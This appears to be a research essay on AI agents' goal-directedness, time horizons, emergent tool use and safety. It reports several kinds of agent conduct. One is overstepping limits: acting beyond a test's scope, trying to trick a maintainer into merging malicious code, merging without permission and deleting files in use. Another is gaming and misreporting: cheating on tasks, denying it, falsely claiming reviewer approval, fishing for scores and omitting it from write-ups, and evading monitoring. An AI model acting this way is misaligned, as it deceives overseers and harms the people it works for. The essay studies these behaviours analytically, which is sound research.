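AISI set agents based on seven models to solve a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nearly all the actions came from one model:

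| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are less reliable than they look. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. Even if they had been, a model type that misbehaves in 6% of runs could still go 44 runs without misbehaving.

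The instructions did not tell the agents to keep to the intended uses of the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI could not establish to what extent the agents thought the scenario was fictional. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

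Experts interpret the same events differently. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell as saying, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasised that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. Both can be right, because Mitchell is talking about the final goal, which people supplied, while Hobbhahn is talking about the steps and subgoals, which the agents chose.

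### Changing one thing at a time

Asking an agent why it acted is little help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a separate set of AISI tests, all five frontier models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The reasoning a model writes while it works is more informative. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit rationale in that reasoning in 72% of episodes of reward hacking (earning a high score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task). But the rationales often presented the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving, so they are better evidence of what the agent planned than of whether it recognised the plan as cheating.

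A better method is to vary one possible cause, hold the rest constant, and see whether the behaviour changes. Kenton and colleagues applied this logic when they asked what a thermostat would do if someone rewired the heater.

| What researchers change | What an agent pursuing the goal should do |
|---|---|
| The instruction, by forbidding the act | Look for another way to the same result, unless it also aims to obey |
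| The reward, so that the act no longer pays | Stop |
| The obstacle, by opening an ordinary route | Take that route if it is easier |
| The opportunity, by removing the means | Find a substitute |

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how instructions affect cheating. Each of 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. One prompt did not mention cheating, one forbade it, and the strictest listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with the plain prompt to 8.5% with the strictest, so much of the cheating depended on whether the prompt explicitly prohibited it.

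The remaining 8.5% is harder to attribute to the prompt. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest version, and the cheating shifted from one type to another, as we would expect from the first row of the table if an agent were set on passing. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each model tried each task only once per prompt, so a rise of one or two runs could be chance.

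In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) compared how imitation and incentives affect cheating, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, although these agents rarely did so when working alone.

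Vaid then changed only the label on the teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. An agent interested only in acceptance should have avoided a method that had just been rejected, so the agents seem to have been imitating their teammate. Imitation doesn't fully explain the results, because the effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record and so nothing to copy. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The agents that had seen an accepted cheat may have drawn a general conclusion about what the setting allowed.

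Changing the reward during training is more expensive, and the nearest thing to it is a comparison of two related models. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as processing data, that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, have the same architecture and pre-training, but DeepSeek then refined V3 mainly on chosen examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Each model faced 180 tasks, 40 of them single and 140 in chains. V3 took shortcuts in 1 of the 180 (0.6%) and R1-Zero in 25 (13.9%). That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the two models' later training differed in more than the reward.

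Thaman also closed off many of the shortcuts, and the rate at which agents took them fell by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents solved as many tasks as before, so they had not needed the shortcuts. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, which fits AISI's view that near-impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules.

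### How well does a goal predict the behaviour?

These experiments show whether a goal matters. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure how much it matters, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The measure is based on Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has one helps predict its behavior.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, each equally often. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

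1. Choose a candidate goal and put a number on each outcome. Here getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
2. Build a family of imaginary mice that pursue this goal with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. The chance that one of them goes towards the cheese is exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)). With β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it almost always gets the cheese.
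3. Find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. That is β = ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives a probability of 0.9.
4. Compare its predictions with random guessing, using the average logarithm of the probability that each gave to what the real mouse did.

goal-seeking model: 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

random choice: ln 0.5 = −0.693

score: −0.325 − (−0.693) = 0.368, or about 0.37 nats

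A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A score of 0.37 means that the goal-seeking model typically gives the mouse's choice about 1.4 times as much probability as random guessing does. Over ten choices, that ratio compounds to about 40. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes the correct way 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes the correct way scores 0.69.

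A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because the measure is based on whether the behaviour is too regular to be an accident. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

The score also depends heavily on which goals one considers. If the candidate goal for the same mouse is moving left, the score is 0, because the mouse goes left half the time. But any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative. A low score is also weak evidence that an agent has no goal, since researchers may have overlooked the one it is pursuing.

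Agents also score lower when their goals are easier to reach. In a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, the researchers enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four. An agent that reached the target optimally scored less as the target grew, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded. The score stayed high when the researchers searched over many possible goals instead of using the agent's actual one. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behavior better.

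The measure also cannot reliably separate a subgoal from a final goal. In the earlier example, an agent repairs a database so that a program will pass its tests. If repairing the database is the only way the agent's actions affect the tests, the agent will score at least as high for the database as for the tests.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because of problems with this definition and with attempts to find goals inside a network. The paper is right that every score depends on a choice of variables. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this by treating the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A more practical limitation is that their method requires running different policies in the agent's environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough.

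### Do language models use the abilities they have?

An agent that fails at a task may be incapable of it or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities should allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

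In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is off by about 10%. Suppose random choices give an average tower of 15.0 cm, the model's accuracy at measuring single blocks should allow 16.2 cm, and its towers average 15.9 cm. Its score is (15.9 − 15.0) / (16.2 − 15.0) = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the accuracy it has.

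Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on four such tasks, with 3, 4 or 5 blocks and 30 runs for each setting. Most models scored below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then continued without doing so.

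The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of the model. Prompting changed the score only somewhat. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring its performance up to its full ability.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's replies. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to be brief, and a third measurement would conflict with that objective. A high score therefore shows diligence in pursuing an assigned goal, and an agent could score high without ever choosing its own goal.

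More recent work also examines models' internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changes to the environment with probes, small programs that try to read the agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead from that activity. If an agent walks away from its target, this method could help show whether it has a different goal or is wrong about where the target is.

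### Agents with an open task or none

It is difficult to find out what a language model would choose by removing its task, though this seems the most direct method. The model needs some text to start from, and "do whatever you like" is still an instruction to do something. Software that keeps feeding the agent its own output will also keep it busy whether or not it has an aim. If the agent then writes about its own nature, it may be imitating the many stories about machines left alone.

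Baker and colleagues' curious agents had no task, but how much they moved the boxes depended on how the designers defined novelty when rewarding it. By the reward test, this behavior did not reflect an independent interest in boxes. Gusev and Bernal Neira's research swarms had an open-ended task, but they also had an instruction not to stop.

Everitt and colleagues cite 2023 work by Hong, Levine and Dragan, who found that earlier language models did not try to accomplish any goal by themselves in ordinary conversation or steer a dialogue towards an outcome over several turns. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes risks from agents in online communities such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But people set up these agents and can tell them what to post, so a surprising message there could come from an owner's instructions.

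A convincing study would give the same model many different openings and sets of tools and count how often it returned to the same pursuit. It would then offer the model an easier alternative, to see whether the model would turn it down to continue.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress in agents is the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs. METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as

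P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

METR states that its time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and a backup program can run unsupervised for years without being able to do any of the tasks. Longer tasks do leave an agent more steps and subgoals to choose. But METR chooses each task and defines success, so the horizon measures ability on assigned tasks and gives no information about what an agent would do unasked.

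The strongest models of late 2026 very probably have a time horizon above 16 hours, but an exact figure is hard to defend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the recent doubling time at about 129 days. At that rate, 12 hours would grow to roughly 60 in ten months, though this is an extrapolation.

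METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but that models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This result bears more directly on self-direction than the time horizon does, because deciding what is worth testing is closer to choosing a goal than fixing a specified bug is.

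Task length is also an uneven scale of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Cheating can also inflate the result. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

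### How often agents do what nobody asked

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking on ordinary tasks. The tracker gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

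An average like this can hide very different behaviour, because a model would score 8.0% if it cheated every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario. The definition is also broad. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. That oversteps a boundary, but may show carelessness more than an attempt to deceive.

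The main measurements differ in what they count and under what conditions:

| Source | What counts | Conditions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Actions outside the test's scope | Hard security challenge, open internet, filters off | 8% of 122 runs |
| Thaman | Shortcuts that defeat the task's purpose | No internet, honest solution available | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| Kouremetis | Cheating | Security tasks | 33.0%, or 8.5% with the strictest prompt |
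| Gray Swan | Cheating or crossing boundaries | Ordinary tasks | 0.8% for the best model, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash |

The zero in Thaman's row is for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it comes from 180 tasks, the true rate could still be about 1%.

All these figures depend on a person or program recognising the behaviour in a record of what the agent did. Thaman checked 50 runs that the software had flagged and 50 that it had not, and found three false alarms and no missed cases. The US standards agency NIST also had people confirm the cheating its tool detected, but warns that the tool may miss some cases. Missed cases would make an agent look better behaved than it is, and the most skilful cheating is probably the hardest to detect.

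Tests can also overstate how often the behaviour occurs, since researchers often build them to provoke it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. Severe cases of evading monitoring appeared in around 2% of sessions (about 170), as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents put changes into the main version of a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved them.

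METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. A catalogue like this cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

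## Whether emergent tool use is a capability milestone

The case for treating emergent tool use as a milestone has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In animals, flexible tool use indicates a general ability to solve problems.
2. Emergent tool use in an AI system indicates the same ability.
3. Tools extend what a system can do and help it make further tools.
4. Therefore, a system that shows emergent tool use has taken a step towards general capability.

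Each part of the case for treating tool use as a milestone has supporters. Cabrera-Álvarez and Clayton write that flexible tool use is uncommon among animals and seems to require a certain level of cognitive processing. OpenAI suggested in 2019 that agents adapting to one another, as in hide-and-seek, might one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behaviour. The idea that tools help make further tools is familiar in AI as recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic stressed in early June that full recursive self-improvement had not happened yet but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

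*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) builds a version of the conclusion into a ranking of AI systems. To reach its "Baby AGI" level, a system must, among other things, extend itself to at least one new family of tools. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks.)

### Tool use and animal intelligence

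Many animals use tools without having to work anything out. Insects and fish mostly use them in a stereotyped way, as Cabrera-Álvarez and Clayton note, while flexible tool use occurs mainly in birds and primates. The skill of an insect such as the antlion at throwing sand isn't evidence that it could solve a different problem.

Rooks and jays support the premise better. They do not normally use tools in the wild, but they have used and made them in laboratories. These birds are unlikely to have evolved a special routine for something they hardly ever do, so they are probably drawing on a more general ability. They also show that the premise doesn't work in reverse, because the absence of tool use in wild rooks does not mean that they lack the ability.

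Primate tool use is weaker evidence of high cognitive abilities than it seems. Cabrera-Álvarez and Clayton caution that many examples may require only learning an object's affordances.

In humans, skill with tools is partly separate from other abilities. People with apraxia, a disorder that can follow brain damage, have trouble with learned skills such as using tools, although their language, senses and basic movements are unimpaired. Brain imaging also suggests that different species can reach similar behaviour by different means. One region of the human brain becomes active when people use a tool or watch someone else use one, but researchers did not find a similar response in rhesus monkeys they had trained to use tools.

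So the premise holds only for an animal that has no inherited routine for using tools and still applies an unfamiliar object to an unfamiliar problem. That is fair evidence of a broader ability, but the inference also relies on what else we know about animals. A jay that uses a tool in a laboratory can also find food, avoid predators and cope with other jays, so we already know it is generally competent.

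### Does the inference carry over to AI?

If a crow had built the hiders' shelters, we could reasonably have expected it to be good at other things too. But the hiders could do nothing outside one simulated world, and even there their skill at arranging boxes and ramps hardly transferred to new tasks.

Language models raise a different problem because they acquire general competence before they start using tools. A model that starts running code during reinforcement learning is using knowledge it already had from pre-training. Its tool use is mostly a result of broad ability, so observing it adds little to what we could learn by testing the model directly.

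More capable models also don't always look harder for tools. In the *LOMEKWI* experiments, the larger Qwen3.5 models mostly ignored unexplained tools and did the arithmetic themselves. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found a related weakness by planting solutions in agents' working environments. The agents came across them more than 87.9% of the time in every configuration, but often did not follow them up. Giving one model a dedicated editing tool reduced its follow-up by between 13.7% and 48.3%, even though its fine-tuning had never included that tool. This is probably because the agent started editing straight away when it had an editor, but had to examine the files first when it didn't.

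An extra tool made the agent less inquisitive, which is evidence against treating tool use as a sign of curiosity or flexibility. But this behavior depended at least partly on the instructions. Telling agents to investigate every file they found raised their success on the tasks with planted solutions, and the same prompt also worked best on the original tasks, which had none.

The main evidence on the other side is how much current agents can do. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete online freelance projects from start to finish, in areas including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. These projects require an agent to combine many tools, and improvement across such varied work is hard to explain by a single narrow skill.

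AI agents' abilities are still uneven across tasks. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models some of its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index.

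More importantly, these results are poor evidence for the premise even where they are impressive. Developers train current agents extensively to use common tools, which means much of their tool use in a freelance project is not emergent. These agents are broadly capable, but a system whose tool use emerged without such training might not be.

### Do self-made tools accumulate?

It is plainly true that tools extend what a system can do. Whether they help it make further tools, and by how much, is less obvious. Suppose an agent's first tool improves its performance by g, and each later tool, made with the help of the one before, adds r times as much as its predecessor. If r is less than 1, the total improvement approaches

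g + gr + gr² + … = g / (1 − r)

With g = 10 points and r = 0.5, the total never exceeds 20 points, however many tools the agent makes. With r = 0.9 the limit is 100 points, and with r = 1 or more there is no limit. Tools help make further tools in all of these cases, but whether the gains run out, and how quickly, depends on the size of r.

No experiment has measured r for AI systems, but there is evidence about whether the process has started. Some comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people build on one another's code. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* treats the speedrun as a record of cumulative human effort. In October 2024, a new method for updating the weights, called Muon, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Four recent improvements are labelled as made with help from AI systems. AI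 is thus adding to a stock of tools that people mostly built. This is a kind of accumulation, but it doesn't show that AI could keep the process going alone.

Agents can also build new components when they have the resources. In FrontierML, a benchmark that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 481*, an agent gets 12 hours, a few examples and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing. It must produce a working model for each of 21 tasks, such as generating screenshots. Stronger agents reliably did better with more money. In 28% of attempts, agents added newly trained parts to an existing model or trained a new one from scratch. But every task starts from the same set-up, so the benchmark measures how well agents make tools but can't show whether one tool leads to the next.

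#### Epoch AI's research test

A better training method is a tool for making better AI systems, so inventing one is a direct test of the premise. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an attempt by Epoch AI to find out whether agents could do this. The comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The test worked as follows:

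1. Epoch chose two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, that had not seen the SDPO paper.
2. It gave each agent 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and cut off access to the internet.
3. It asked each agent to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. The agent had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results.
4. Researchers then compared the improvement with the one that SDPO achieves.

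On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at similar training times the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned only in passing in its write-up that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), and Sol left its reruns out. This matters for accumulation because a later agent that relied on these write-ups would be building on improvements that did not exist. Similarly, the research swarms discovered that their own checking software had accepted invalid proofs.

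Epoch then tried newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, so carrying out the right idea was a bottleneck, as well as finding it.

The test covers only one invention, and Epoch presents the results as preliminary. SDPO is also a demanding comparison because researchers chose it after it had worked, while many human attempts at new training methods fail and never become well known. An agent that matched the average human attempt would still have scored badly. Still, the result is strong evidence that these two models could not reliably invent an important new training method from scratch, even with thousands of dollars of computing.

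#### Evidence in the other direction

Agents do better at improving something that already exists and has a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip, Claude Fable 5 found a technique 7.6% faster than the record, although the agents also exploited loopholes in the task. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a method that continues training a model while it works on a problem. For one of the calculations in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, it produced code over 15% better than the best human versions. The engineers who set the problem described the strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

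This fits Anthropic's description, reported by The Decoder, of Claude handling incremental work between major changes of approach. Ten successive 7.6% improvements in speed would still roughly double it, if they didn't get harder to find. Past human research gives little reason to expect that, since researchers usually find the easy improvements first.

Results in mathematics are harder for a sceptic to dismiss. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has solved several of Paul Erdős's problems, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved his 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof showed that some arrangements have more such pairs than Erdős thought possible. People had looked for these arrangements for 80 years without finding any, so the model cannot have been repeating a known answer.

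*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that results like these might count as new knowledge, whereas sceptics often attribute them to recombining training data. It compares reinforcement learning with checkable answers to natural selection, since both produce variations and keep those that succeed, and says this process can create knowledge. The dispute may not matter much for accumulation, because a tool made entirely from old parts can still help someone make the next one, much as Epstein's pigeons solved a new problem by joining familiar skills.

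Reuse does matter. A mathematical construction is a product when a model finds it, and becomes a tool only when someone uses it to prove something else. If AI systems regularly solved problems with constructions that earlier systems had found, and did so faster as the number of available constructions grew, that would be good evidence of a high r. A list of separate solutions, however remarkable, is evidence that AI can invent things but gives little evidence of whether its inventions build on one another.

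### Thresholds, scales and forecasts

People use "milestone" in at least three ways. It can mean a threshold that has consequences once a system crosses it, such as a duty to add safeguards. It can mean a point on a scale that shows where a system stands compared with others. It can also mean a forecast, where an event today is treated as a sign of what will happen later. Emergent tool use could be useful as one kind of milestone but not as the others.

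Two proposals from Google DeepMind use scales. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate systems by performance and generality. A "Competent AGI", for example, would match at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, learning and reasoning, and compare a system on each with a sample of adults. Here is how several schemes treat tool use:

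| Scheme | Kind of milestone | Role of tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Scale with six levels, from 0 to 5 | No requirement of its own |
| Burnell and colleagues | Scale for each faculty | One sub-ability within one faculty |
| Kardashev-style scale | Series of thresholds | At least three tools for its first level above fixed automation, a new family of tools for "Baby AGI" |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | No threshold of its own |
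| EU AI Act, Annex XIII (as adopted in 2024) | List of factors that regulators weigh | Access to tools is one factor |

#### Scales

Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to concern what a system can do rather than how it does it. On their scale, an agent that invents a calculator gets the same credit as one that can do the same sums unaided. The invention would raise the agent's rating if it improved performance on many tasks, but one useful tool would hardly affect a rating that depends on most tasks.

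According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues treat agents as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality based on how many different tasks an agent has mastered. A tool that opened up a new kind of work could then move an agent up the scale even if the agent remained far from general.

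Both approaches leave the choice of tasks open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also notes that there is no established procedure for changing Google DeepMind's levels or benchmarks over time, so people can dispute whether a system has reached a level.

Burnell and colleagues place tool use under "generation", the faculty of producing outputs such as speech, movement and computer commands. They say this faculty covers carrying out an action, not deciding which action to try. Recognizing that an object could serve as a tool would therefore depend more on other faculties, such as problem solving and the mental flexibility that they include among executive functions. A system could be excellent at operating tools but poor at discovering them, and the combined profile could show this difference.

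Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving human participants the same tools. But a memory test becomes a test of web search if the system can look up the answer. They compare counting this as memory to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. So when a system's score jumps after it gains a tool, the system may be more useful even though the model's own abilities have not improved.

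#### Thresholds

Company safety frameworks set thresholds for outcomes that could cause serious harm. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, borrowed levels from laboratory biosafety and linked dangerous capabilities at each level to required precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets a "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches it if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a threshold for fully automating the work of any of Google's teams of AI researchers.

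An agent would need tools to reach either of these research thresholds, but neither threshold depends on how it learned to use them. This seems sensible, because an agent that learned to run experiments from thousands of demonstrations could speed up AI research as much as one that taught itself. Epoch's test is more relevant to the thresholds than hide-and-seek is, because inventing training methods is part of the research they cover.

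The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model can pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models based on criteria in Annex XIII, including a model's size, number of users, ability to learn new tasks, level of autonomy and access to tools. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists the ability to use tools among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk, and separately lists access to tools among the contributing conditions.

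It is useful to separate a model's access to tools from its abilities because the two can change independently. A developer can give a model a web browser in an afternoon, which changes its access but not its abilities. A model may also become much better at finding uses for a command line it has had for months. Emergent tool use is a capability, so regulators who look only at the list of tools a developer supplied could miss it.

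Autonomy is an equally poor measure of capability. Morris and colleagues grade it on a separate scale, from "AI as a Tool" to "AI as an Agent", and predicted that full autonomy would probably be practical only once systems outperformed 99% of skilled adults on most tasks. By late 2026 people were leaving agents to work unsupervised for long periods, although none of the six models that Hong describes met an ordinary employer's standard. These agents may not be fully autonomous in Morris and colleagues' sense, which includes knowing when to consult a person. But how much independence people give a system evidently depends on cost and their tolerance for mistakes as well as on what it can do.

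The Kardashev-style scale comes closest to treating tool use itself as a threshold. Its first level above fixed automation requires a system to succeed at least 60% of the time with three or more tools under slightly changed conditions. That is easy to check, but a developer could meet it by training a model on three more tools. "Baby AGI" is more demanding because the system has to expand its own range of tools and must also meet other conditions, including steady improvement in several fields.

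#### Forecasts

Emergent tool use has a doubtful record as a predictor of AI progress. Anyone who concluded from the hide-and-seek experiment in 2019 that AI would soon become much more capable was right, but the progress came largely from language models trained on human writing, not from agents that learned everything by competing. That correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that emergent tool use will predict future progress.

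A fairer test would compare many systems to see whether those that discover tools early later improve faster than others of similar ability. The Qwen3.5 results give some reason to doubt that they would, since the models most willing to try unknown tools were the weakest at the task. However, those models had little need for tools, so a proper test would use problems that none of them could solve without tools.

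Learning from experience may be a better leading indicator. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, and suggest that acquiring it could speed up progress to the next level. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that AI systems struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 have since become the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Unlike the agents in most tests of tool discovery, an agent that retains what it learns from one attempt to the next can build on its own discoveries, including any tools it makes.

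## Whether self-directed tool use is a safety warning

An agent that builds on its own discoveries may also build on some that its developers would have forbidden. The argument for treating unplanned tool use in a test as an early sign of danger runs as follows:

1. A learner that finds means its designers did not foresee will find some that they did not check.
2. Some means, such as computing power, access and information, help with almost any goal.
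3. More capable systems find more of these means.
4. Therefore, unplanned tool use in a test warns of harm when people put the system to use.

Designers cannot check a method they have not thought of, so an inventive agent will sooner or later use one they have not checked. Most unchecked methods are harmless, though. The seekers that learned to ride on boxes, for example, surprised Baker and colleagues but did no harm. People who see self-directed tool use as a safety warning therefore need a reason to expect harmful discoveries, and they usually appeal to reward hacking or instrumental convergence.

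### Reward hacking

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives simple examples of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of its task. One agent's reward depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but its reward measured the height of the red brick's top at the moment of release, so the system stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

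The bucket is a tool by the working definition, because the agent controls it and uses it to change what the agent observes. Wearing it is also emergent tool use, assuming nobody rewarded or demonstrated wearing buckets. Reward hacking and emergent tool use are both possible because the reward depends on the result and leaves the agent free to choose the means. Wearing the bucket is cheating because it defeats the designers' purpose, but the reward the agent receives contains no information about that purpose.

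Tasks that an agent cannot solve honestly make this worse. If every honest attempt scores 0 and one attempt happens to use a shortcut that scores 1, only the shortcut scores above average. Training then strengthens the shortcut and weakens everything else the agent tried, including stopping to report that the task is impossible, unless the designers reward such reports.

### Instrumental convergence

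A reward hack usually exploits a flaw in one task. Instrumental convergence is the broader idea that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same means, because those means are useful for so many goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

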